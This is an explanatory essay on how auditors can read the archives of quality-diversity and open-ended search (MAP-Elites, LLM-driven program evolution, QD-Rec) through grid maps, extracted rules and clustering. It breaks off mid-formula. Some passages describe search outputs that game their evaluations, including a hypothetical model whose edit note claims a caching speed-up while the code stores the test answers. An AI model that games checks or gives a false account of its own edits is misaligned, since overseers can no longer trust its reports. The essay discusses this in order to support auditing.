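# Making the archives of quality-diversity and open-ended search readable to human auditors

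## What a search archive keeps and what an auditor needs to know

Quality-diversity algorithms look for a good solution of each kind instead of a single best one. An engineer who uses them to design robots gets the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. Open-ended search has no fixed goal. It keeps producing tasks, designs or programs and saves those it rates as new or interesting. Both methods store their results in an archive, which soon grows to hundreds or thousands of entries.

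The auditor is the person who has to answer for what such a run produced, whether a safety reviewer or the engineer who launched it. Auditors rarely have time to read every entry, so they need condensed views such as grid maps, extracted rules, clusters, family trees, and reports written by language models. Most of these views start from what the search stored, which is surprisingly little of what it tried.

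### How MAP-Elites fills its grid

The most widely copied design is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user supplies a quality measure, which is a single number for how good a solution is, and a behaviour descriptor, which is a short list of measured features that the user cares about, such as a robot's height, weight and energy use per metre. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals, which together form a grid. Each cell of the grid is a niche, such as "tall, light and efficient", and holds at most one solution, called its elite, which is the best the search has found there so far. The cells can also come from a Voronoi tessellation, which assigns every point to the nearest of a set of centres, as Mouret (2018) explains in *Discovering the Elite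 Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*.

A run begins with a batch of random solutions, each in the cell where its descriptor puts it. After that the algorithm repeats four steps until time or money runs out:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and take its elite as the parent.
2. Make a copy of the parent with random changes, or mix it with another elite.
3. Run or simulate the offspring, and measure its quality and its behaviour descriptor.
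4. Look up the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty, store the offspring there. If the occupant is worse, store the offspring and discard the occupant. Otherwise discard the offspring.

In one experiment, Mouret and Clune searched for soft robots made of small cubes of muscle, soft tissue and a stiff bone-like material. Quality was the distance a robot covered in ten simulated seconds. The two descriptor features were the share of bone and the share of the available space that the body filled, and the final grid had 128 × 128 cells. Across the map, fast two-legged robots resembling rabbits gradually gave way to slow ones with heavy shells. The maps also showed a narrow strip of unusually fast robots, all one cube thick, which owed their speed to a quirk of the simulator. Mouret and Clune think an ordinary optimiser might have needed hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal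 that strip. The example shows why such archives appeal to anyone who wants to inspect a search, since the exploit was visible on the map, though Mouret and Clune describe their data as preliminary.

The aim has a compact formal statement, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, set out. Write J(x) for the quality of a solution x and M(x) for its behaviour descriptor. For every value m that the descriptor can take, the search should find

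x\*(m) = the x that maximises J(x) among all x with M(x) = m.

Descriptors are usually continuous, so there are infinitely many values of m and no archive could hold all the answers. MAP-Elites therefore divides the descriptor space into s cells, C₁ to Cₛ, and settles for the best solution in each. The target becomes a sum over cells:

J\* = Σᵢ max { J(x) : M(x) ∈ Cᵢ }, for i = 1 to s.

The same sum over the cells filled so far is the QD-score, a common measure of progress. *GAE* (2026), which describes a later program-search system, points out that this score can never fall, because a new solution replaces the one in an occupied cell only if it scores higher. This holds as long as quality scores are not negative. An auditor therefore should not take a rising QD-score as evidence that the search is still going where its owners intended.

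### When a language model decides what is new

MAP-Elites cannot add kinds of cell that were not in the original grid, and Mouret and Clune concede that this rules out open-endedness by definition. Open-ended systems replace the grid with a judgement of novelty.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a system in which one language model, the scientist, invents tasks to test what another model, the subject, can do. The archive starts with a few trivial tasks. In each round, the system shows the scientist a random sample of archived tasks, and the scientist writes a new one as code. The system converts the new task into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and uses it to find the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist compares the new task with these and discards it unless it is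 "interestingly new". The subject attempts each task that is kept, and the archive stores the task, marked as a success or failure if the result is consistent.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds yielded 1,330 tasks, and about a fifth of the proposals still passed as new at the end. Human raters found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. That is reassuring about the tasks in the archive, but the raters saw only those tasks, so their ratings don't show whether the other proposals were rightly rejected.

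The practice of asking a language model what is interesting goes back to *OMNI* (2023), which kept the tasks that the model labelled boring but multiplied their chance of selection by 0.001. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), invents simulated worlds for a robot to train in. It discards any task that the language model acting as judge labels uninteresting, and any whose code still fails to compile after five attempts. But it archives the tasks that the robot tried and failed to learn, because these failures help the model to propose a next task of the right difficulty.

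An auditor can see an empty cell on a MAP-Elites map and ask whether nothing can exist there or the search failed to find anything. An open-ended archive has no cells, so even if the judge rejects a certain kind of task a thousand times, the archive shows no gap where those tasks would have been.

### The program-evolution loop

Many recent systems apply these ideas to computer programs. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for watching and steering such runs, describes a four-stage loop that all these systems share. A database holds a population of candidate programs. The system picks one or more parents from it, usually favouring high scores. A language model reads the parents and proposes a code edit. An evaluation function runs the edited program, scores it and returns it to the database.

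In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the model usually edits a program by specifying a passage to find and the text to replace it with. It also sees a few other archived programs as inspiration. The model's edits are deliberate, unlike the random changes made by classical evolutionary algorithms, and in many systems it attaches a sentence or two on what it meant to do. Those sentences are valuable to an auditor, though they record the intention behind an edit and not what the new code does.

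The rule for choosing parents decides which regions of the archive get further attention. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, offer several such rules. One gives each program i a weight

wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − median F)) × 1 / (1 + Nᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the program's score, σ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, λ sets how sharply the rule favours high scores, and Nᵢ counts the offspring that the program already has. A strong program with no offspring is a likely parent. After ten offspring its weight has dropped to an eleventh of what it was. A small change to λ can thus shift a whole run towards or away from a family of programs, and no single entry will bear a trace of it.

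These systems store programs in different ways. The report on AlphaEvolve, the best known of them, mentions MAP-Elites and separate subpopulations, or "islands", as inspirations but gives no further details, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, gives each island its own grid and keeps a separate list of top performers across all islands. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for document retrieval, also uses one grid per island, with code length and edit distance from the rest of the population as the two features. These features keep the population varied, but a reader learns nothing from them about what a program does.

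### What the archive leaves out

The archive holds the entries that the search has kept, while the full log records everything the search generated, including what it rejected or overwrote. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) express nearly the same distinction in symbols. If Hₜ is the history of all programs evaluated up to step t, and S is the score, then the elite archive is TopK(Hₜ, K; S), the K highest-scoring programs in that history. Anyone who has the history can compute the archive from it, but the history can't be recovered from the archive. In their experiments with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune built archives for the rival algorithms this way, by recording every candidate and sorting them into the grid afterwards.

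Suppose a search makes 5,000 evaluations on a grid of 400 cells. At most 400 entries survive, so at least 92% of what the search tried appears only in the full log. Real runs often keep an even smaller share. The last row below shows the neural-network experiment, in which networks learned to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel artificial retina.

| Run | Candidates generated | Entries in the archive | Share visible only in the full log |
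|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5,000 | at most 400 | at least 92% |
| Task discovery, Lu and colleagues | 5,000 | 1,330 | about 73% |
| Soft robots, Mouret and Clune | about 1.4 million | at most 16,384 | at least 98% |
| Retina networks, Mouret and Clune | about 20 million | at most 262,144 | at least 98% |

Program-evolution systems can keep even less. The default settings in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) limit a run of any length to 25 programs across five islands, plus an archive of the ten best.

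The percentage matters less than why an entry is missing. Overwriting an elite is often harmless, because a better solution of the same type replaces it. This holds only if the descriptor captures what the auditor cares about. If the features are code length and edit distance, a higher-scoring program can overwrite an entirely different kind of program that falls in the same cell.

Other candidates never reach a cell. ShinkaEvolve compares the embedding of each proposed program with those of the programs on its island. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, another language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and a rejected program never runs. Rejected programs would therefore be missing even from the history that Gupta and colleagues define, which starts at evaluation. AlphaEvolve can put new programs through increasingly difficult tests and drop the weak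 ones early.

The omission that should worry an auditor most is the absence of programs rejected for cheating. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reviews the candidates and rejects those that get a high score by exploiting the evaluation function. Only validated programs go into the database. This is sensible engineering, since the search would soon produce more exploits from any it kept. But an auditor who read only the database would see no evidence that the search had ever produced one.

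A search can keep more than this. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (Suwandi, Yin and Murphy, 2026) describes a system that designs kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two data points are. The system keeps every accepted program and marks the best one in each cell as its elite. A program must pass the highest of three levels of checks to be accepted, so the archive still excludes failed attempts. Size is not a good reason to discard the log, since Gupta and colleagues released records of more than 3.1 million generated candidates with their scores.

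### The auditor's questions

A study by Liang and colleagues suggests what people want to know about a run. Eight engineers and researchers thought aloud while looking at a ShinkaEvolve run of only 50 programs. One complained that none of the abundant information helped explain what was going on. Two wanted a global summary, "like a report", of the directions that the programs had explored. An experienced user on the research team routinely pasted code into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was. The study was small, and these people wanted better programs and were not auditing anything. Still, experts had trouble understanding 50 programs, so auditors would have trouble understanding 1,330 tasks.

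An auditor's own list would run roughly as follows.

- What kinds of thing did the search find? The archive holds the material for an answer, and a grid map or clustering, the automatic grouping of similar entries, can put it in order.
- In what proportions? A MAP-Elites archive is a poor guide here. A cell holds one elite whether three candidates landed in it or three thousand.
- Where did the entries come from? Mouret and Clune traced four elites back through long routes across the map to one and the same random ancestor. An ancestor that has since lost its cell survives only in the log. Some of the searches that Gupta and colleagues tested also draw parents from the full history now and then, so a parent may never have belonged to the elite archive at all.
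- What did the search try and drop? By construction, the archive has almost nothing to offer on this.
- Has the direction changed? The final grid mixes elites from the first hour with elites from the last, and an answer needs dated entries or a series of snapshots.

The archive by itself settles the first question and perhaps half of the third.

### Faithfulness, completeness and drift

The auditor has to know how far to trust the answers, whatever form they take. Increasingly, a language model writes them up as a report. An imaginary archive of 400 tasks can serve as an example, with 240 arithmetic puzzles, 120 coding exercises and 40 tasks in which a model has to talk a person into something.

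Faithfulness is how far a summary's statements are true of the entries it describes. A summary is unfaithful if it states that a program can check the answer to every task in the imaginary archive, because persuasion tasks have no answer key. Leaving things out is a different fault. The working rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as faithful even if it omits details or uses broader terms than the source. Faithfulness has to be judged against the source itself. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes the first large study of the problem, in which Maynez and colleagues found invented content in over 30% of machine-written summaries. They also found that ROUGE, a standard score for word overlap with a reference summary, did not track faithfulness, and a summary of an archive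 can likewise use all the right words and be wrong.

Completeness is the degree to which a summary covers what is in the entries, in proportion to their share of the archive. A report that accurately describes only the arithmetic and coding entries is fully faithful, but it omits the persuasion entries, which make up a tenth of the archive. A report that gives persuasion half a sentence is also incomplete, though less so.

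*SAUCE* (2026), a method for checking summaries of conversations, turns both ideas into fractions:

- faithfulness = facts in the summary that the source supports ÷ all facts in the summary
- completeness = facts from the source that appear in the summary ÷ all facts on a list drawn from the source

The second denominator is harder to choose. A language model will often extract more than a hundred facts from a ten-minute recording, so *SAUCE* asks for only the most important ones, repeats the request five times, and pools the lists. With an archive of a thousand programs, the choice of what is important would matter far more, and the list could easily omit a rare but alarming kind of entry. The denominator also depends on which source is used. A summary can be complete with respect to the archive and still omit the 92% of candidates that only the full log contains.

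Drift is a change over time in what the search explores, away from what its human overseers wanted or can understand. It is a property of the search, not of the summary. Suppose one of the first hundred tasks in the imaginary archive was about persuasion, compared with thirty of the last hundred. That is drift if the overseers had asked for tests of mathematics and programming, but if they had asked for the widest possible variety, the search might be working as intended. The counts can show that something changed, but whether the change was unwelcome depends on what the overseers wanted, so it helps if they write that down before the run starts.

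Changes during a search can also undermine its measurements. Ding and colleagues let a system learn its behaviour descriptors from human judgements of which solutions look alike. They warn that descriptors learned from early, random solutions are unlikely to fit the better ones that come later, so they collect new judgements and refit the descriptors as the search proceeds. Refitting keeps the archive sensible, but maps from the start and end of the run no longer have the same axes.

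## Grid maps and extracted rules

The simplest way to read a MAP-Elites archive is to draw it as a heatmap. If the behaviour descriptor has two features, each gets an axis, and each cell becomes a square coloured by the quality of its elite. Mouret and Clune drew one for their retina networks, with total connection cost on the horizontal axis, modularity (how cleanly a network splits into separate clusters) on the vertical axis, and performance as the colour. A reader can follow a row to see how performance changes as connection cost rises while modularity stays the same.

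A bright patch on a heatmap shows only the best network of each kind, and most of the others the search tried there may have been poor. A heatmap is therefore more useful to an engineer who wants to know what is possible than to an auditor who wants to know what the search usually produces.

### Archives with more than two features

Many archives have too many features to show on a single two-dimensional map. In *Automated, Explainable Rule Extraction from MAP-Elites archives*, Urquhart, Hart and Hoehl (2021) described delivery plans by nine features, each divided into five intervals, which makes 5⁹ = 1,953,125 cells. Such an archive can be drawn as a set of two-feature maps, or slices, one for each combination of the other features' intervals. With five intervals per feature, three features need five slices and nine need 5⁷ = 78,125.

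Another remedy is to replace the regular grid, as *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (2016) does, with Voronoi cells whose centres lie exactly in the middle of each cell. A common way to find these centres is to start with any set of points, assign each location in the space to its nearest point, move each point to the middle of its region, and repeat. The user chooses the number of regions, so it no longer multiplies with every added feature. This keeps the archive to a manageable size, but the regions of a nine-dimensional space don't form rows or columns that a reader can follow.

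A parallel coordinates plot shows all the features at once. Each feature has a vertical axis, and each solution is a line that crosses every axis at its own value. *A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems* (2021) recommends such plots because MAP-Elites may replace an enormous space of solutions with a smaller one that is still too large for the user. The paper also shows the history of a single cell, which the final map leaves out. Parallel coordinates help a user who already knows what to look for, such as low emissions at a moderate cost. They are less useful for revealing patterns, and Urquhart and colleagues found trends hard to make out even with fairly few lines.

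### Coverage and QD-score

Two numbers often stand in for the picture: coverage, and the QD-score from the previous section. For a grid of s cells, where xᵢ is the elite of cell i and J(xᵢ) its quality,

coverage = number of filled cells ÷ s

QD-score = Σ J(xᵢ), summed over the filled cells.

Suppose a search for fast robots has produced this archive, with speed as the quality.

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
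|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | 6 | 4 | empty |
| Medium height | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Short | 5 | empty | empty |

Six of the nine cells hold a robot, so coverage is 6 ÷ 9, or about 67%. The QD-score is 6 + 4 + 8 + 7 + 3 + 5 = 33.

An archive with robots of speed 4 in six cells and speed 3 in the other three also has a QD-score of 33. Its coverage is 100%, and its fastest robot is half as fast as the best one in the table. Anyone who reports the QD-score should therefore also report coverage.

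Both numbers also depend on how the designer divided the space into cells. If the designer had used height alone, the same six robots would compete for three cells. The survivors would have speeds of 6, 8 and 5, so coverage would rise to 100% and the QD-score would fall to 19, even though the search had found the same robots. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed scores that need no cells, and *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) introduces another, which measures how well a collection covers the behaviour space with good solutions. These scores avoid arbitrary cell borders, but they still depend on the choice of features.

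Coverage also depends on which cells the denominator includes. Mouret and Clune include only the cells that can be filled. If no short, heavy robot can exist, coverage in the example is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. In practice nobody knows how many cells can be filled, so a low figure is hard to interpret. The largest archive that Urquhart and colleagues report has 1,523 solutions and fills less than 0.1% of its cells.

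*Loreley* (2026), which describes a system for evolving programs at the scale of a whole code repository, reports final archive coverage between 14.1% (18 of 128 cells) and 17.2% (11 of 64). *Loreley* cautions against using these percentages to rank the tasks, because the archives have different numbers of cells and different axes. In one campaign the axes also changed during the run, because the system recomputed them after every eight new program states using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

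High coverage also does not show that a search was purposeful. When Mouret and Clune compared four methods in the retina experiment, random sampling had the second-highest coverage, ahead of an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance.

### Extracting rules from the archive

Readers of a heatmap have to find the patterns themselves. Urquhart and colleagues wanted the computer to write them down as short rules that a logistics planner could check. They studied parcel delivery in the centre of Frankfurt. A large vehicle can deliver a parcel directly or leave it at a micro-depot, a small storage site near the centre, for a courier to deliver on foot, by bicycle or by electric van. Four of the nine features are outcomes that the planner wants to keep low: emissions, delivery time, running cost and fixed cost. The other five describe the plan: the share of parcels that go through micro-depots,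 the number of depots in use, and the number of deliveries by each of the three types of courier.

They ran MAP-Elites ten times on each of five versions of the problem, with 500,000 evaluations per run, and merged each version's ten archives by keeping the best plan in each cell. The merged archives each held between 113 and 1,523 plans, for a total of 3,860. For each outcome, they labelled a plan "low" if it fell in the lowest of the five intervals, then looked for rules that predict the label from the other five features.

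One method, CN2, builds rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then emissions are low". It looks for conditions whose matching plans are, as nearly as possible, all low-emission or all high-emission, and drops rules that match too few plans. The other method, genetic programming, starts with random expressions made of conditions joined by AND, OR and NOT, and evolves them to be accurate and simple.

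They scored each rule by its precision, the number of plans it matches correctly divided by the total number it matches. The table shows each method's most precise rule, or the shortest of these if several tie.

| Outcome | CN2: precision (correct ÷ matched) | CN2: conditions | Genetic programming: precision (correct ÷ matched) | Genetic programming: conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | 0.79 (48 ÷ 61) | 2 | 0.80 (16 ÷ 20) | 3 |
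| Short time | 0.64 (96 ÷ 151) | 2 | 0.74 (65 ÷ 88) | 4 |
| Low running cost | 0.55 (29 ÷ 53) | 4 | 0.78 (7 ÷ 9) | 8 |
| Low fixed cost | 0.64 (18 ÷ 28) | 4 | 1.00 (17 ÷ 17) | 3 |

Under the evolved rule for time, which is easy to follow, a plan is fast if it uses hardly any walking couriers, few cyclists, many electric vans and a moderate number of depots. Most planners would find the eight-condition rule for running cost harder to follow, because it contains a negated clause and nested alternatives. Urquhart and colleagues conclude that the longer evolved rules deserve more trust, but people without a computing background will probably find the CN2 format easier to read.

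The precision figures, however, overstate how accurate the rules are on the whole archive. Low values were rare for most outcomes, so the experimenters discarded plans with high values at random until the two groups were equal, and measured precision on what remained. Only 535 of the 3,860 plans were fast. The evolved rule for time wrongly matched 23 of the 535 slower plans in the balanced sample. At the same rate, it would wrongly match about 143 of the 3,325 slower plans in the whole archive, and its precision would drop from 0.74 to about 0.31. That is still better than the 0.14 expected from random guessing, but about two in three of the plans it matched would be slow. The rule also matches only 65 of the 535 fast plans.

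Some rules carry almost no information. One of the three best CN2 rules for fixed cost matched 331 of the 332 plans in its sample, half of them wrongly. An auditor should therefore ask for three numbers with any extracted rule: its precision on the whole archive, the share of relevant entries it matches, and how common the outcome is overall.

The most useful result for an audit came from comparing the rules with a domain expert's expectations. Before seeing the rules, the expert listed what ought to lower each outcome, and the experimenters checked which of these beliefs the rules supported. The expert expected low emissions to require few electric vans, because making batteries pollutes, but the rules tended to recommend more of them. The rules were accurate for the archive because the optimiser's model did not include battery production. The disagreement exposed this omission, which nobody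 would have noticed on a map of quality scores. To an expert who did not know about battery pollution, the rules would have looked sound.

*Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024), a survey, describes this work as a recent extension of MAP-Elites and lists readable explanations during the search as a future direction. *BASIL* (2025) instead makes the archive entries themselves readable. It evolves sets of explicit rules for how an agent should act, and uses the complexity of a rule set as one of the archive's features, so users can choose between simpler and more elaborate policies. Readers don't need to extract rules from individual entries, but they still have to go through the whole archive to learn what the policies have in common.

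### Prototypes and smooth archives

Some researchers show people a few examples instead of rules. In *Smooth solution space exploration by introducing local similarity search*, Ricchiuti, Saunders and Hagg describe an earlier system of Hagg's that automatically grouped the solutions and showed the user the most representative one, or prototype, from each group. The next round of search then started from the user's favourites.

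Neighbouring cells in an ordinary archive have similar descriptor values but can otherwise hold very different entries, so a reader who assumes that a cell's neighbours resemble it may be badly wrong. Ricchiuti and colleagues changed the quality measure to reward each entry for resembling those in nearby cells, aiming to make the map easier to browse without a separate grouping step.

In one experiment, each entry was a small square of a single colour. The grid recorded how vivid and how bright the colour was, but not its hue (red, green or blue). In a standard archive, the hues were scattered at random. The reward for resemblance, based on the seven nearest cells, reduced the average distance from an entry to its closest match from 0.167 to 0.063 or 0.050, depending on the version, and patches of similar colour appeared on the map. The average distance between all pairs of entries hardly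 changed, so the archive was tidier but about as varied overall.

A second experiment, with shapes drawn from eight points, showed that making an archive smoother can reduce its variety. One version of the reward cut the average distance between shapes from 0.184 to 0.111, while with another version it was 0.192. The search selects the entries in a smooth archive partly because they look alike, so an auditor should check whether the archive lost variety.

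### What the axes leave out

The colour experiment also shows the main weakness of grid maps. The standard archive and the two smoothed ones filled 98.3%, 98.3% and 98.5% of their cells. When Ricchiuti and colleagues redrew all three with hue held constant, the maps looked nearly the same, although their real colours were arranged quite differently. Because a blue can be as vivid or as dull as a red, a search that gradually abandoned every colour but blue could still fill the same cells, and an auditor could not detect the loss from its coverage.

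The same could happen to the imaginary archive of 400 tasks from the previous section. If its grid recorded the length and difficulty of each task, persuasion tasks could replace arithmetic puzzles of the same length and difficulty without changing the map. The designer has to choose the axes before the run, so they are least likely to capture changes that nobody expected.

A varied map can also hide similarities between solutions. *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization* (2020) points out that elites with very different behaviour often have similar genomes, the descriptions from which the search builds them. These genomes cluster in one high-performing region of the space of possible genomes. A map full of different behaviours may therefore show many variants of one design, and a flaw in that design could affect them all.

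### QD-Rec, where the archive grew but its diversity did not

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) describes a recent system from the company Sakana AI that applies quality-diversity search to recommendations. The system shows how poorly an archive's size can reflect its variety. Each entry pairs an item from a fixed pool with a written reason for choosing it. For example, the system might recommend one of 6,332 American companies as a takeover target for Walt Disney and explain why it would be a good fit. There is no limit to the number of reasons that can be written for this limited set of items.

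In each round, the system picks an item, favouring those that look promising or differ from items already in the archive. A language model then writes a reason, using three archived entries as examples to adapt, combine or avoid. A second model compares the new entry with its three nearest neighbours in the archive, which are found with an embedding. If the second model classifies the entry as novel, the archive accepts it regardless of its quality. Otherwise, the entry must beat its nearest neighbour in a blind comparison to replace it.

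A run starts with ten entries and makes 1,000 evaluations. Ishida and colleagues describe the resulting archive with four measures:

- quality, the average score of the entries
- diversity, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings
- coverage, the share of filled cells when PCA flattens the embeddings onto a 25 × 25 grid
- archive size, the number of entries

They also tested two simpler versions. "Novelty" picks items at random and shows the model no examples, while "Novelty+Evo" adds the examples but still picks at random. The table gives averages over five runs in two settings, both with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the writer. In the second setting, the task is to recommend machine-learning papers to a researcher who studies open-ended search.

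| Setting | Version | Entries | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover targets for Disney | Novelty | 143 | 0.19 | 0.326 |
| | Novelty+Evo | 188 | 0.23 | 0.322 |
| | QD-Rec | 262 | 0.27 | 0.318 |
| Papers for a researcher | Novelty | 468 | 0.39 | 0.489 |
| | Novelty+Evo | 247 | 0.26 | 0.504 |
| | QD-Rec | 353 | 0.30 | 0.523 |

For Disney, the full system's archive is 83% larger than the simplest version's and has much better coverage, but it is slightly less diverse. For the papers, the largest archive also has the highest coverage but is the least diverse of the three. In other settings, such as recommending children's books, size and diversity rise together. Size, coverage and diversity measure different things, and larger archives are not consistently more or less diverse.

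The same gap appeared within single runs. The experimenters had recorded every addition, replacement and rejection, so they could replay how the archive developed. Diversity changed little after about the first 100 evaluations, while the number of entries kept growing through the remaining 900. Ishida and colleagues suggest this is likely because the judge checks whether a new entry differs from its nearest neighbours but does not require a minimum distance between embeddings. New entries can therefore contain different reasons but stay within the region the archive already spans, which raises the count but not the average distance between pairs. This explanation is plausible but has not been tested against a version with a distance requirement, because all the versions they tried share the same admission rule.

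The diversity figure depends on the embedding model. When Ishida and colleagues repeated some runs with a different one, diversity rose in every case, and for QD-Rec on the Disney task it went from about 0.32 to 0.52. They attribute the rise to the new model spreading texts more evenly, and conclude that diversity and coverage are comparable only within one embedding space.

An average over all pairs also changes little when the search adds a rare entry. If an archive of 200 entries has a diversity of 0.350, adding one that is twice as far from all the others as they typically are from each other raises diversity only to 0.353. A flat curve is therefore good evidence that the archive as a whole has stopped spreading out, but the search may still have added an entry unlike any before it, and that could be the one an auditor most needs to read.

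## Grouping entries by similarity and drawing them as a map

A grid map needs features that somebody chose before the run, and research papers, programs and free-form tasks often have no obvious ones. For such archives, the usual method is to turn every entry into an embedding, group the entries whose embeddings lie close together, and reduce the embeddings to two dimensions so that each entry can be plotted as a dot. An embedding can have a thousand numbers, so reducing it to two loses much of the information. Each step also involves choices that can change the map even when the archive stays the same.

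### Choosing what to embed

An auditor can embed either a program's code or the language model's explanation of its edit. Embedding the code groups programs with similar code, while embedding the explanation, as EvoMaestro does, groups programs whose edits the model described in similar terms.

A model might generate a program with an explanation that it saves time by storing intermediate results, when the code actually stores the answers to the test cases. On a map of explanations, this program would appear among ordinary efficiency improvements. On a map of code, it might appear near other programs with long lists of constants. An auditor who draws both maps could start with the entries whose neighbours differ most between the two. This would be a quick way to choose what to read, though a difference would not prove anything about a particular program.

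The choice of embedding model matters too, as it did for QD-Rec's diversity scores.

### Finding groups

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the entries into K groups, where the user chooses K. It looks for the grouping that minimises

Σₖ Σ ‖x − μₖ‖², for k = 1 to K, with the inner sum over all x in group k,

where x is the embedding of an entry and μₖ is the average embedding, or centre, of its group. The algorithm finds the centres with the same assign-and-move loop that places the centres of Voronoi cells, and stops when nothing changes. The result depends on where the centres started, so a different random seed can produce different groups.

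K-means clustering puts every entry in one of K groups, even an entry unlike all the others. Suppose seven entries lie along a line at 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 20. With K = 2, the best grouping is {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12, 20}. The entry at 20 pulls the centre of the second group to 13.25, which is outside the range of the other three, and the list of groups doesn't show that this entry is unlike them. With K = 3, the entry at 20 gets its own group, but the user would have to know to ask for three groups.

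McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, argue that k-means suits unfamiliar data badly for these reasons, and because it assumes that clusters have a regular, bell-shaped spread. They prefer HDBSCAN\* (usually written HDBSCAN), which looks for dense regions and can leave entries unassigned. It works in five steps:

1. For each entry, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. This "core distance" is small in crowded regions and large in empty ones.
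2. Redefine the distance between any two entries as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. This pushes isolated entries further away from everything else.
3. Start with all entries linked in one group, then gradually lower the distance at which two entries count as linked, so that the group breaks up.
4. If a piece that breaks off has fewer entries than a minimum size, treat those entries as having fallen out of the group. If at least two pieces are large enough, treat the break as a real split.
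5. Keep the set of non-overlapping groups that last longest as the distance shrinks, and leave the remaining entries unassigned.

The last step needs a measure of how long a group lasts. McInnes and Healy define λ as 1 divided by the linking distance. For each entry in a group, they subtract the λ at which the group appeared from the λ at which the entry leaves. The group's stability is the sum of these differences.

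With k = 2 and a minimum group size of three, the entry at 20 separates from the other six entries above at distance 9. Those six split at distance 7 into two groups of three, which stay intact until distance 2. Each of these groups has a stability of 3 × (1/2 − 1/7), or about 1.07, for a total of 2.14. The group of all seven entries has a stability of 1/9 + 6/7, or about 0.97. HDBSCAN therefore returns the two small groups and leaves the entry at 20 unassigned.

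The unassigned entries are worth an auditor's attention because rare entries tend to be among them. Software usually labels them "noise", and a report that lists only the clusters would omit them. If the minimum cluster size is ten and the search has produced eight persuasion tasks, those eight cannot form a cluster, however similar they are.

### How many clusters a reader can use

With more clusters, each name can be more precise, but the names also become easier to confuse. Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, measured this trade-off on Twitter bios, the short descriptions users write of themselves. They took seven sets of 21,599 to 41,927 bios, collected around American political events, and clustered each set once for every number of clusters from 2 to 50, producing 343 clusterings. They used a Gaussian mixture model, which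 resembles k-means but allows clusters of different shapes and sizes.

A language model, Gemini Pro, named each cluster. For each clustering, the experimenters then tested whether the names were informative by showing Gemini Pro the list of names with 1,000 bios, one bio at a time, and asking it to pick the cluster each bio came from.

As the number of clusters grew, the bios within each cluster became more alike, although the gains levelled off around the middle of the range. Accuracy fell across the whole range, partly because a longer list contains more wrong answers, and it also fell when the experimenters assigned bios to clusters at random. But in a regression that controlled for how closely each bio matched the correct name and the nearest wrong one, each additional cluster still multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.97. At that rate, going from 10 clusters to 40 would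 cut the odds by more than half.

The names worked best when they were clearly different. Miller and Alexander compared bios and names by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. When a bio's similarity to the correct name was 0.2 higher than its similarity to any other name, Gemini Pro was right about 75% of the time. When the gap was 0.1, it was right about half the time.

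Miller and Alexander suggest using 16 to 22 clusters. They ranked each number of clusters by how far the real clusters beat random ones, once for accuracy and once for a measure of overall agreement, and the two rankings cross repeatedly in that range. The range is only a rough guide, because the rankings also cross at a few higher numbers and don't show how large the differences are. The same model wrote the names and took the test, with no human readers involved. An easily named cluster may also be useless, such as their cluster of tweets in which a bot repeats "Check the weather app."

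Sorting the 1,330 tasks in Lu and colleagues' archive into twenty clusters, a comfortable number to read, would put an average of 66.5 tasks in each. A dozen unusual tasks would probably share a cluster with a larger group, and the cluster's name would describe the larger group.

### What each projection preserves

Three common ways of flattening embeddings preserve different things, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues explain in their 2025 review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*.

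| Method | What it tries to preserve | Usual number of dimensions | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | as much of the overall variation as possible | 1 to 100 | preparing data, drawing maps |
| t-SNE | which entries are neighbours | 2 or 3 | drawing clusters |
| UMAP | which entries are neighbours | 2 to 10 | drawing clusters, preparing data |

PCA works like choosing the angle from which an object casts its widest shadow. Separate groups can overlap in the shadow, but no two entries can appear further apart than they are.

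t-SNE starts by turning distances into probabilities. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between entries i and j, the probability that i would pick j as a neighbour is

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all entries k other than i.

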